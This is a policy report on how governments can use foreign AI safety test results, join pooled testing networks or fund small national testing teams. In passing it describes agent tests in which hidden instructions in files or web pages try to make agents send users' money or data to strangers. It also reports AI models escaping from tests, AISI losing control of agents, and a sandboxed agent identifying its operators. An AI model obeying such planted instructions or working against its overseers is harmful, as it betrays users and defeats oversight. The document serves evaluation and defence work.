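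Its reports on single models are more current and name the product, but they cover a narrower range of dangers, of which the best documented involve cyber attacks. CAISI publishes assessments of Chinese models, while the newer US testing process is classified. A ministry may therefore learn more from the US government about a Chinese model it could download than about an American one it wants to buy.

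The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, offers a broader view. More than 100 specialists contributed to the 2026 edition, according to the law firm Trowers. The report's *Second Key Update* (2025) lists an advisory panel with members from 30 countries, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, so some states without an institute have input. However, the panel gives only technical feedback. The report brings together research from many places, but it makes no specific policy recommendations and does not test the model a ministry is about to buy.

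| Publication | What anyone can read | What outsiders do not get |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report | Trends across more than 30 models | Most scores for named models; details of high-risk tasks |
| AISI's reports on single models | Scores, test conditions and limits, with the most detail on cyber attacks | Full transcripts; dangerous details |
| CAISI's assessments | Findings on several Chinese open-weight models | Results of the classified US testing process |
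| International AI Safety Report | A review of research on AI risks | Test results for a particular purchase, which the report does not aim to provide |

### What governments did with the Mythos report

Foreign governments had their best opportunity so far to rely on AISI on 13 April 2026, when it published the results of its test of Mythos Preview. Very few people outside Anthropic's chosen partners could examine the model. From the results, AISI concluded that organisations should install security updates, control access to their systems and keep comprehensive logs.

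On 28 April the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told reporters that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from AISI's work. She said Britain would work with France, Germany, Canada and other middle powers on AI security (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). She also promised to publish, in July, best practice on evaluating models.

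In April, Germany's cyber security agency, the BSI, was talking to Anthropic but had no direct access to test Mythos, The Decoder reported. Germany's National Security Council later decided to set up a German institute. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* reports that an industry group described it as explicitly modelled on AISI. A large country evidently saw AISI's success as a reason to copy the institute as well as to cooperate with it.

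The clearest example of reliance comes from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. Its bulletin *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026) took its main evidence on what the models can do from AISI. It added its own evidence about the consequences, such as a rise in the number of critical software flaws reported each day from about 10 in 2022–25 to almost 20 after 1 April 2026. It also discussed what this could mean for banks and payment systems, which AISI had not tested. WHO asks medicines regulators to work in much the same way, using the foreign assessment for what it covers and adding local knowledge.

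The bulletin also shows what can go wrong without the full records. It gives Mythos Preview a 68.6 per cent success rate on expert-level tasks, without mentioning that AISI's original report gave 73 per cent. It estimates that a 100-million-token attack costs $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview and about a fifth of that, or at least $1,000, with Claude Opus 4.8. AISI had put a run of the same length with slightly older Opus models at about $85. Discounts for text that a model reads repeatedly may explain much of the gap. Anyone with AISI's billing records could check this in a few minutes, and the answer matters to a bank estimating how many criminals can afford an attack.

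### What states without an institute rely on

New Zealand, Switzerland and Nigeria do not appear on the lists of countries with an institute. Official advice from all three in 2026 made little visible use of AISI's work. (Several countries call their cyber security agency the National Cyber Security Centre, or NCSC, so the country matters in what follows.)

In *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*, New Zealand's NCSC relied on Anthropic's own report about Mythos and did not mention AISI. It told readers that other frontier models could also find flaws in software, but could not automatically turn those flaws into working attacks. It would have been useful to include AISI's April tests, in which GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview. Those tests involved attacking a network with planted weaknesses, which is easier than exploiting a newly discovered flaw, so the NCSC's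 advice was not necessarily wrong, but it could have led readers to think that only Mythos was a concern.

By June New Zealand was openly relying on Australia's work. *Cyber readiness in the Frontier AI era* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, adapts an Australian government advisory and credits it. The paper says government agencies do not need access to the most advanced models to stay protected, provided they follow existing security standards. This supports the case for reliance, since an agency can fix its passwords and install updates without testing an AI model. However, the NCSC did want some first-hand experience, and later that month it said in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* that it was accessing frontier models itself.

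*Use of AI in vulnerability management*, published by Switzerland's NCSC on 1 May 2026, does not name any model or cite any test. It describes the scale of autonomous AI attacks as unclear and recommends familiar measures such as updates, access control and staff training. Swissinfo reported that the Swiss financial regulator was in contact with banks and the federal cyber security office about the new technology. Switzerland has a carefully designed route for relying on American assessments of medical devices, but it seems to have no comparable route for AI models. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Council announced priorities for 2026*, the government planned to examine that year whether to expand a federal AI coordination office.

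Nigeria's national cyber emergency team, ngCERT (2026), based an advisory on attacks it had observed in the country, including phishing, ransomware and business email fraud, and named AI-driven techniques as one of the causes. No foreign institute could have supplied this evidence, because it concerns what criminals are already doing to Nigerian organisations. It is less informative about what they will be able to do in six months. *DG NITDA Calls for Urgent Action on AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (Oluka, 2026) reports that in April the head of Nigeria's technology agency, NITDA, called for urgent national action on AI-driven threats ahead of the launch of a cyber security advisory council.

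According to the Nigerian website Meiza, NITDA has also advised organisations to limit ChatGPT's browsing of untrusted websites, because a page with hidden instructions could compromise users even if they clicked on nothing. That advice is sensible and specific, but NITDA also told them to keep the GPT-5 model fully patched, which customers cannot do because OpenAI runs and updates the model. A country that relies on foreign findings still needs someone of its own who understands the product.

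Ireland, which belongs to the EU but has no institute of its own, was unusually open about its sources. Its NCSC said in its *statement on Anthropic’s Mythos Preview model for defensive cyber security purposes* that it had reviewed the published technical material and that the model was unavailable for independent testing, so readers could tell how much the agency knew at first hand.

Governments may have cited AISI so rarely because its findings would hardly have changed their advice. Nearly every agency recommended the same basic precautions, as did AISI. Singapore has an institute, yet its cyber security agency (CSA)'s *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026), issued two days after AISI's report, still used "reportedly" when describing some of the models' abilities. Test results are more useful for deciding how urgently to act and which systems to fix first, and public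 advisories may not show this influence.

### Partial reports and late reports

Critics of reliance can point out that the institutes publish only part of what they know, often when a model is already on sale. For example, when AISI found weaknesses in GPT-5 before its release, OpenAI could act on them immediately, but a foreign ministry had to wait until someone told it about them.

Late results matter less for some decisions than for others. A hospital that takes months to choose and install a system can usually wait two weeks for a test report. Open-weight models trail closed ones by several months, so a country that read AISI's April report on Mythos had until roughly the autumn to prepare for similar abilities in models that anyone could download. It had less time to prepare for criminals who bypassed a closed model's safeguards on the day the model went on sale.

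The reports' omissions are a more serious problem, especially for safeguards. A ministry can work around missing details of a hacking test, but it cannot choose the safer product if the institute does not name it. Some secrecy is necessary, since a full account of a model's weaknesses would help people exploit them. Giving a foreign government a confidential copy carries much less of that risk, and medicines regulators already exchange such copies under confidentiality agreements.

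AISI could offer something similar if developers agreed, starting with a short statement of which version it tested, which safeguards were on and which faults remained. Britain's offer of April 2026 did not go that far. Reuters named three countries, France, Germany and Canada, and all of them now have institutes or are setting them up. The countries that most need the full reports still have only the public ones.

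## The case for pooling tests among governments

A government that only reads other countries' reports has no say in what the testers examine, but it could gain one by joining the work. Supporters of pooled testing want each government to contribute what it has, such as native speakers of its languages, technical specialists, and knowledge of the crimes its people suffer. AISI can measure a model's hacking ability on its own, for example, but it needs help from Kenyans to judge whether an answer in Kiswahili would be useful to a swindler. Several teams would test the same models, so no country would have to trust a single tester.

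Ten governments have had a body for pooling tests since 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Just before the network first met, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) advised it to focus on urgent safety topics where its members could achieve more together than separately.

### The Network and what its members have agreed

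The founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. After talks in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the United Kingdom its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

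NIST (2026) wrote that CAISI would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network, as well as for rigorous measurement. Other members presumably look after their own interests too.

In February 2026 the members published a statement, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, with eight practices on which they agreed. Evaluators should:

- decide what a test is for before they design or run it;
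- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work;
- choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, and set up the test accordingly;
- check the quality of their results, for instance by reading transcripts;
- report each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- estimate uncertainty and make test conditions realistic;
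- consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures.

An official without technical training could use most of this list to check a test report. The members left harder questions open, including how much evaluators should disclose about dangerous abilities and what they should do first when money is short. They agreed that somebody should test complete AI systems as well as the models inside them, but they did not agree on how to do it. The lack of an agreed method matters to a hospital, for example, because it uses a complete system and never the model alone.

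The Network met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which the British technology secretary had promised in April. The document is for evaluators inside and outside the member countries, and it is much more specific than the February statement. For example, it recommends using 70 to 80 per cent of the questions to tune the prompts and keeping the rest for the final score. It also advises evaluators to compare automated graders with human markers on a representative sample, and to record which company hosted the model, because the same model can perform noticeably worse on one host than on another. A ministry that buys access through a reseller could run a few published tests to check whether the model performs as well as it should.

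The guidance covers only automatically marked tests, mostly of capability. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, and tests of how a model tends to behave, and it does not explain how to write new tests or interpret results. A newcomer could therefore use it to run an existing test properly, but not to build anything like AISI's cyber ranges.

Three members published papers on the questions left open in February. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Singapore wrote about testing whole systems, and Canada argued for being as open as possible except about details that would help an attacker. The French paper has the most direct advice for a poor country. It recommends identifying the decision that a test will inform and the results that would change it, then starting with quick tests and running more thorough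 ones only if the quick tests find something. The Network plans to focus particularly on agents in its next guidance.

### The 2024 pilot

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used three public sets of questions, on school mathematics, reading comprehension, and general knowledge in fourteen languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* explains that they aimed to compare testing methods. The members knew that leading models already scored close to full marks on two of the three sets.

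In mathematics, the American team measured 96.4 per cent, the British 94.8 and the Singaporean 89.9, although all three had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The teams exchanged code and went through the transcripts together. They found that they had allowed answers of different lengths and used different methods to pick the final answer out of the model's text. After they corrected these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

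This is good evidence for pooling. Anyone who had seen only Singapore's first figure would have thought the model made more than twice as many mistakes as it did. The Singaporean team might never have looked for an error if two other teams had not got higher scores.

On reading comprehension, the model scored 73.3 in the British team's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the American team's. The scores differed this time because of the teams' methods, not because of a mistake. The American team had asked the model to reason before answering and had spent longer on the instructions it gave the model. A government that receives a single score needs to know how much effort the testers put into raising it.

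Only the American institute ran the test in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, which may have lowered the other scores. The members concluded that native speakers could help make such tests fairer, and they followed up in February 2025 with an exercise in ten languages.

### The 2025 exercise on AI agents

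In July 2025 every member except the United States took part in a larger exercise to test agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyber attacks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

For the fraud and leakage tests, the members prepared 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks were criminal, such as finding a fake passport, and a safe agent would refuse them. In others the user wanted something harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. The rest were innocent requests with a risk that the agent ought to notice, such as posting a batch of messages when one included a password. The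 tools were all simulated, so no agent could do real damage.

Singapore ran the main tests on Moonshot, its own testing software. France contributed tasks, and Kenya wrote ten new ones about fraud, phishing and impersonation. People from the member institutes marked the transcripts in their own languages, and two automated graders marked them too.

The larger of the two agents, a closed model, passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average, and the smaller, open-weight one passed 23 per cent. Not all the failures were dangerous, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not complete it. In English, the agents were unable to complete about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks.

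Safety was slightly better in English overall, but only for the larger model. With 156 tasks and a single run, the pass rate for one model in one language has a margin of error of up to about eight points, so small differences between languages may be due to chance.

The two automated graders did badly. One disagreed with the human markers on 15 to 36 per cent of transcripts, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. In most types of task, disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The graders were usually too lenient. For instance, they classed a request to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one as harmless. In Mandarin, however, both were stricter than the human markers.

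A lenient grader makes a model look safer than it is. If human markers would pass 40 of 100 transcripts, a grader that disagreed with them on 30, always leniently, would pass 70. A health ministry that relied on automated grading in Kiswahili could approve an unsafe product because of such a score. The less reliable of the two graders was a model whose developer claims support only for English, so a better choice of grader might have reduced the problem, though the other grader was weakest in the same languages.

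In the cyber part of the joint exercise, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models on 119 hacking puzzles from public collections. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the official summary, reports that doubling the limit on each attempt from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. Seah and colleagues add that uncertainty stopped falling after about five attempts per puzzle. These findings were useful to testers with little money, but they applied to weak models. Less than a year later, UK AISI found that the best models were still improving at 100 million tokens.

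Raising the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random, lowered the success rate of one of the two models. It was Model E according to Seah and colleagues, but Model F according to the official summary.

The published accounts of this exercise name none of the models, so no ministry could have used the scores to choose a product. The members had warned that they cared more about methods than results. Pooled testing as governments have practised it is therefore seriously limited for someone who has to approve a system next month.

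### Who controls a joint test

The fullest criticism of these exercises came in November 2026 from researchers in Britain and South Africa. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue that a country can take part in evaluations for years without becoming able to run one itself. Adan also co-wrote the 2024 advice to the Network.

The argument rests on two kinds of control. Design authority is the power to decide what to test and how, including what counts as harm and how to score it. Infrastructure authority is control over the computers, data, money and model access that a test needs. Kenya's fraud tasks show how a country can have some design authority without controlling the infrastructure. Kenyan researchers wrote the tasks, but Singapore wrote the marking guides and ran the models on its own platform.

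Adan and colleagues combine the two kinds of control into four configurations. They looked for each configuration in twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, selected from more than 200 sources.

| Configuration | Who controls the design | Who controls the resources | Example | African projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Outsiders, wholly or partly | Outsiders | Kenya's part in the agent exercise | 4 |
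| Dependent innovation | The local team | Outsiders, or the team has none | Uhura, a test in six African languages | 5 |
| Constrained independence | The local team | The local team, wholly or partly | Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation | 3 |
| Execution without design | Outsiders | The team that runs the test | The EU's AI Office in the agent exercise | 0 |

Money alone does not explain the differences in independence. Adan and colleagues rated only two projects as highly independent. In one, Sunbird AI studied how much recorded speech a speech-recognition program needs in two African languages. It used about 20 hours on advanced chips, with a grant from the Hewlett Foundation, and kept control of its data, methods and publication. In the other, a South African team studied the mood of tweets in five languages and managed with university computers, some paid cloud services and volunteers.

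At the other extreme, hospitals in five African countries collected ultrasound scans of unborn babies for a study led from Barcelona, but had no documented part in its design or analysis. The Spanish team did all the analysis on one ordinary graphics card, so expensive hardware was not the obstacle to a larger role for the hospitals.

Uhura's designers, a community of African researchers, tested OpenAI and Anthropic models through the companies' online services. OpenAI gave them free credits, and several of Uhura's authors worked for OpenAI. The designers published freely, but either company could have ended the work by withdrawing access. Of the twelve projects, those that controlled their design but not their resources were at most partly independent.

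That finding is weaker than it seems, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge. They count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so a team without resources could hardly score high. Some of their classifications are also debatable. Their rule treats free credits from a technology company as partial control of resources, and they apply it to Lelapa AI, a South African company. Yet they class Uhura and two other projects that used such credits as wholly dependent on outsiders. Applying the rule to those three projects would move them to another row of the table, though their independence would still be only partial.

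The two projects with high independence also worked with models their teams had trained or adapted themselves, so they did not need a developer's cooperation. Even AISI needs that cooperation for closed models.

### The roles of the ten members

Adan and colleagues then checked whether the same division appears among richer countries by recording each member's role in each of the three joint exercises. This gave 29 records, because there are ten members and the United States missed one exercise. The role is unknown in seven of the records because the report on the pilot names only its three leaders.

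| Member | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages and cyber, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| United States | Led, ran models | Commented on analysis | Did not take part |
| Japan | Not documented | Co-led, ran models | Translated, marked |
| Australia | Not documented | Ran models | Ran models |
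| France | Not documented | Contributed a cyber test, marked | Wrote tasks, ran models |
| South Korea | Not documented | Translated, marked | Ran models, marked |
| EU AI Office | Not documented | Commented on analysis | Ran models |
| Canada | Not documented | Translated, marked | Translated, marked |
| Kenya | Not documented | Marked | Wrote tasks, translated, marked |

The leaders of each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Canada and Kenya have no documented model runs. Canada is rich and has its own institute, so poverty cannot be the whole explanation, and Adan and colleagues conclude that how the members organise joint testing also matters.

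They also point out that the graders were least reliable in languages whose speakers had little control over the tests. Kenya did not choose the graders. Two of the three worst results were for Indian languages, but no Indian institution belonged to the Network.

Adan and colleagues acknowledge that their records may omit some roles, since reports tend to describe the leaders' work more fully. They also acknowledge that the records do not show whether Kenya and Canada chose to specialise in languages or had no other option, whether Kenya could have repeated the tests alone, or whether the division of control caused the graders' errors. A simpler explanation for those errors is that AI models learn from far less text in Telugu or Kiswahili than in English.

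Adan and colleagues want each participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of an exercise, including its scoring, so that participants have real control. They also want participants to be free to publish separately and to keep using the tests they helped build. Organisers, in their view, should set out terms of access in writing that last several years, and should check automated graders in every language. Kenya's role in the agent exercise did not fully meet any of these conditions.

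### What the records say in the Network's favour

The same records support a more favourable reading. Kenya marked answers in one exercise and wrote tasks for the next, five months later. Its ten tasks made up about an eighth of the fraud tests, and they tested models used worldwide on scams that worry Kenyans. Both reports list Kenyan staff among their authors.

France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office have no recorded model runs in February 2025, but all three ran models in July. Australia ran models both times. Japan co-led and ran tests in February, then did translation and marking in July. The Network's members probably divide up the work afresh each time, since Japan would hardly have moved down a fixed hierarchy so quickly.

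Who runs the models may also matter little to a ministry, as long as its own staff can read the transcripts and challenge the marking. Kenya's staff did read them. The more serious problem is that a new model can make an old result useless within months, and nothing in the published record gives Kenya the right to repeat the exercise when one appears. Adan and colleagues had found no further joint exercise by October 2026, fifteen months after the last. A country that depended on the Network for test results would have received none of its own on any model released in that time.

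### Agreements between two countries

Some governments also cooperate in pairs. Britain and Australia signed a memorandum on 25 May 2026. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists three aims: to share information on AI capabilities, risks and good testing practice, to do joint research, and to support the Network. According to the UK government's *UK and Australia agree deeper ties to tackle AI risks*, the institutes will also share research findings. Australia had already signed a similar memorandum with Canada in March, so countries can make these agreements without Britain.

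Britain's June statement with Germany promises less about findings. According to the text reproduced in the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, the two governments agree to share best practice on evaluation, align their research priorities and exchange knowledge and expertise. The subjects include the effect of advanced AI on cyber security. The German minister called the cooperation "open by design" and said it was meant to be compatible with work involving other partners.

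Neither the Australian overview nor the German statement promises a partner access to unreleased models or confidential test reports. The institutes may share these privately, and a signed agreement makes that easier. Both agreements are also between institutes, so a country without one would have to offer a cyber agency or a university instead.

### The Paris Call

France tried to bring companies into the same kind of cooperation with the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November 2026. The text, also available as the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), starts from the argument that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of advanced AI alone.

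*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Call, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The companies also promise mechanisms for shutting systems down. The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it was too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

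The promise about alerts could help small states more than anything else in the agreements between institutes. When models escaped from tests in the summer of 2026, foreign governments found out because the companies chose to tell the public. With a working alert system they would find out sooner, but only if the signatories pass warnings to governments outside the group. The promise also has no deadline, so it is hard to say when a signatory has broken it.

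### What a new member could gain

Neither of the Network's 2026 statements explains how to join, and the July statement lists the same ten members the Network started with. EU countries such as Ireland are already represented indirectly through the European Commission. A regional organisation in Africa or South-East Asia might be able to join in the same way, which would spread the work among several small governments.

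Australia's experience suggests that a country can contribute before it has an institute. It ran models in both 2025 exercises, though its institute was still being set up in May 2026. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, the government borrowed researchers from the national science agency, a university, a non-profit institute and two small companies. Many countries without an institute could assemble a smaller group like this.

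Nigeria is an example of what a newcomer to joint testing could contribute. Its cyber emergency team already records phishing and business email fraud in the country, and its specialists could turn real cases into test tasks, as Kenya's did. Native speakers could mark transcripts in Hausa, Igbo or Yoruba. An exercise the size of the 2025 one would produce 312 transcripts per language, 156 for each of two models. Marking them at ten minutes each would take about 52 hours, though translating the tasks and the simulated tools would take longer.

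In return, Nigeria would learn how the tested models behave in its languages, which neither AISI nor CAISI is likely to find out on its own. Its officials would gain experience reading transcripts and would know whom to call in London or Singapore when something went wrong. They would also have some influence over the Network's next guidance.

Much of the rest is available without joining. Anyone can read the guidance and the reports on the exercises, and Moonshot and Inspect, AISI's testing software, are free. As far as the published record shows, membership would not bring early access to new models, because developers grant that to individual institutes.

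A new member would have the most bargaining power before it handed over its tasks and its speakers' time. At that point, it could ask for the right to keep the finished tests, rerun them on later models and publish the results. With those rights, its own staff could test the next model without waiting for another joint exercise.

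## The case for a small national testing team

A government that wants to run its own tests needs people who know how. Supporters of a national team think five to twenty such people would be enough to be useful. They could check suppliers' claims, read foreign test reports critically, and test things that no foreign institute has reason to test.

Even one such person could have improved the Nigerian advice on patching GPT-5 and the New Zealand advice on Mythos.

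Many governments have created offices for AI safety but lack the technical skills to evaluate AI systems. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of advanced AI. They found that most had relatively strong institutions and organisation but were weaker at technical evaluation and at verifying that companies comply with rules. The assessment used only public information, so it may have missed governments that test AI systems without disclosing it.

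### The proposal for an African institute

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single AI safety institute for the whole continent. The institute would test models developed in Africa, study risks in the region and develop policies to reduce them. The paper also calls for test sets in at least 25 African languages, as part of a system for detecting AI-generated falsehoods early. In the index it uses, only 11 of 41 African countries showed any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability, though the data ended in November 2023.

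Some of their examples are harms that a tester in London would be unlikely to look for. In Ghana, fraudsters use deepfakes to impersonate people's relatives and ask for mobile money. In Southern Africa, AI tools for maternal health may repeat biases because their data leaves out local practices. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) argues more generally that the new institutes monitor only frontier models and have no tools for the AI that poorer countries already use. The paper overlooks the Network's fraud tests, to which Kenya contributed, but neither AISI nor CAISI is likely to test a maternity chatbot in Zambia.

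Computing power is one obstacle. Africa hosts less than 1 per cent of the world's supercomputers, and Segun and colleagues say the shortage makes it difficult for African groups to run complex automated tests of frontier models. But simpler tests need very little computing power, as the prices below show.

Lasting funding may be harder to find than computers. Adan and colleagues report that all twelve African projects they studied depended on grants, free credits or other support that ended with the project. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but no documented computing equipment of its own. That is probably better than having equipment but no lasting team, because a team can rent computers for a week but needs years to build up experienced staff.

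The proposal does not seem to have led to a continental institute so far, but smaller steps have followed. AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) describes a new research hub at the University of Cape Town, supported by a Canadian development agency and the British foreign ministry. Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* instead suggests a permanent regional task force, set up by a working group of the Africa AI Council. Either body could write a Hausa test once and share it with several countries. But it could hardly check every product those countries' health ministries want to buy, so national teams would still have work to do.

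### What Australia gets for its money

Australia has published more than most countries about what a new institute costs. The government released ministerial papers under freedom of information law in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026). They give a budget of A$29.8 million over four years and A$7.9 million a year after that. The institute is a branch of the department with four teams. One tests AI systems, another tracks new risks, and the other two advise agencies and work with regulators.

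The average of about A$7.5 million a year is one sixteenth of the A$120 million a year that Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget* reports for Britain's AISI. The article also reports that the Australian institute received only A$3.5 million for its first financial year. When David Pocock, an independent senator, questioned the funding in parliament, the industry minister, Tim Ayres, replied that the institute would get stronger over time. Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* calls for up to A$100 million a year, partly to help Australia lead a growing industry.

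The papers do not give staff numbers. If each post costs A$250,000 a year including equipment and overheads, which is only a guess, the average budget would pay for about 30 people, perhaps seven or eight of them testers. That would be typical, since *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* puts the average new institute at US$10 million and a few dozen staff. At that rate, a minimal testing team of five would cost A$1.25 million a year and a team of twenty A$5 million. Many countries would pay lower salaries, but they would not pay less to use commercial models.

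The institute got started quickly. The government announced it on 25 November 2025 and planned to have in-house testing of frontier models working by 30 April 2026. In a July speech, *AI Safety Forum*, Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said the institute had begun testing such models with technical partners in its first month of operations and had hired people who had worked at AISI and Google DeepMind. It is working with the non-profit Gradient Institute to study what happens when many AI agents interact, and with CSIRO, the national science agency, to study how people can oversee capable systems.

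Charlton did not name the models tested or give any results, so outsiders cannot yet judge the quality of the testing. Australia also started with experience that many countries lack, because its researchers had already run models in two of the Network's exercises.

### Free tools and ordinary access

A new team can use Inspect, the testing program AISI released in April 2024, instead of writing its own software. Each test has a set of questions or tasks, a procedure for getting the model to respond, and a rule for scoring the responses. The same test can run on a commercial model over the internet or on an open-weight model in the team's own building. Inspect also supports longer conversations, tool use, and automated grading.

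In November 2024 AISI added Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of ready-made tests. AISI's Engineering Playbook, from June 2026, made public parts of the wider system that its researchers use to run evaluations. These save a newcomer many months of programming, but choosing a suitable test and noticing when one has gone wrong still require judgement.

A sensible first project is to repeat a published result. The team picks a public test and an open-weight model with a published score, runs the test with settings as close to the original as it can, and compares the scores. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the team has to find out why. The cause could be a small detail of the set-up, like those that lowered Singapore's mathematics score in the 2024 pilot. After tracking down such an error, the team will read other people's scores more carefully.

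This is cheap even for demanding tests. Five attempts at each of the 119 public hacking puzzles from the Network's 2025 exercise, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, would use at most about 1.5 billion tokens. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI's July 2026 study of open-weight models, estimates that 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, the whole set would cost at most about $700 with GLM-5.2 and $18 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

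Testing agents requires more caution than running question-and-answer tests. Even AISI lost control of its agents in July 2026, and a team of five would have fewer people watching. In an earlier experiment, AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer system. Despite AISI's initial precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its human operators. AISI has published a free sandboxing toolkit, and the Australian government's cyber security website offers guidance in *Securing AI testing environments*. A new team would do well to start with question-and-answer tests and keep any agents off the live internet.

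### Open-weight models as an early warning

A small team has the most freedom with open-weight models. It can install one on its own or rented machines, so confidential patient records never reach the developer. The developer cannot change or withdraw the model during the work, and the team can repeat the test on the same version a year later. With these models, a country can control both the test and the resources for running it, which Adan and colleagues call design and infrastructure authority.

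Such work is useful for forecasting too, because AISI's July 2026 study found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks. The easiest 18 were designed for people with no security training, and the hardest 8 for experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and ten runs on The Last Ones, the simulated company network.

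| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None named; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

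The last row shows why it helps to have someone who reads the full results as well as the headline. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the network than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking in its time. "Four to seven months" therefore describes GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model, better than it describes DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI considers its network results weaker evidence than its results on the 70 tasks because it has only a few networks. It also could not tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

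AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models' capabilities slightly, since it made no special effort to elicit their best performance. The models' safeguards barely hindered testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and AISI simply asked again.

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes an AISI estimate that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months means the best closed models can handle tasks about two to three times as long as the best open-weight ones can. If progress speeds up, the same lag will mean a larger difference in ability.

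After each AISI warning about a closed model, a small team can use the gap to tell its government roughly when to expect a downloadable equivalent. It can then test new open-weight models as they appear to check the forecast. If the gap holds, models that can break into a network like Zero Energy will be free to download in the first half of 2027. A hospital group could use the months before then to replace old machines and arrange for someone to watch its network at night.

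The calendar is rough and covers only cyber attacks. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the unusually large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, was still well below the newest closed models. A national team that repeated the same tests every few months would see whether the gap between open-weight and closed models was growing or shrinking without waiting for AISI to publish.

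### A worked example: 300 questions for a clinic assistant

In this invented example, a health ministry wants to offer patients an AI assistant that answers questions about medicines. Its testing team collects 300 questions of the kind patients really ask, in the language they use. It asks the complete product each question once, with the supplier's instructions and filters in place. Two clinicians mark every answer against a written definition of "dangerous", which includes advice that would lead someone to take a harmful dose or put off emergency care. They find 6 dangerous answers, or 2 per cent.

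The questions have to be independent of each other. Thirty questions asked in ten wordings each would produce 300 answers, but much less information than 300 independent questions, because a model that gets one wording wrong will probably get the others wrong too.

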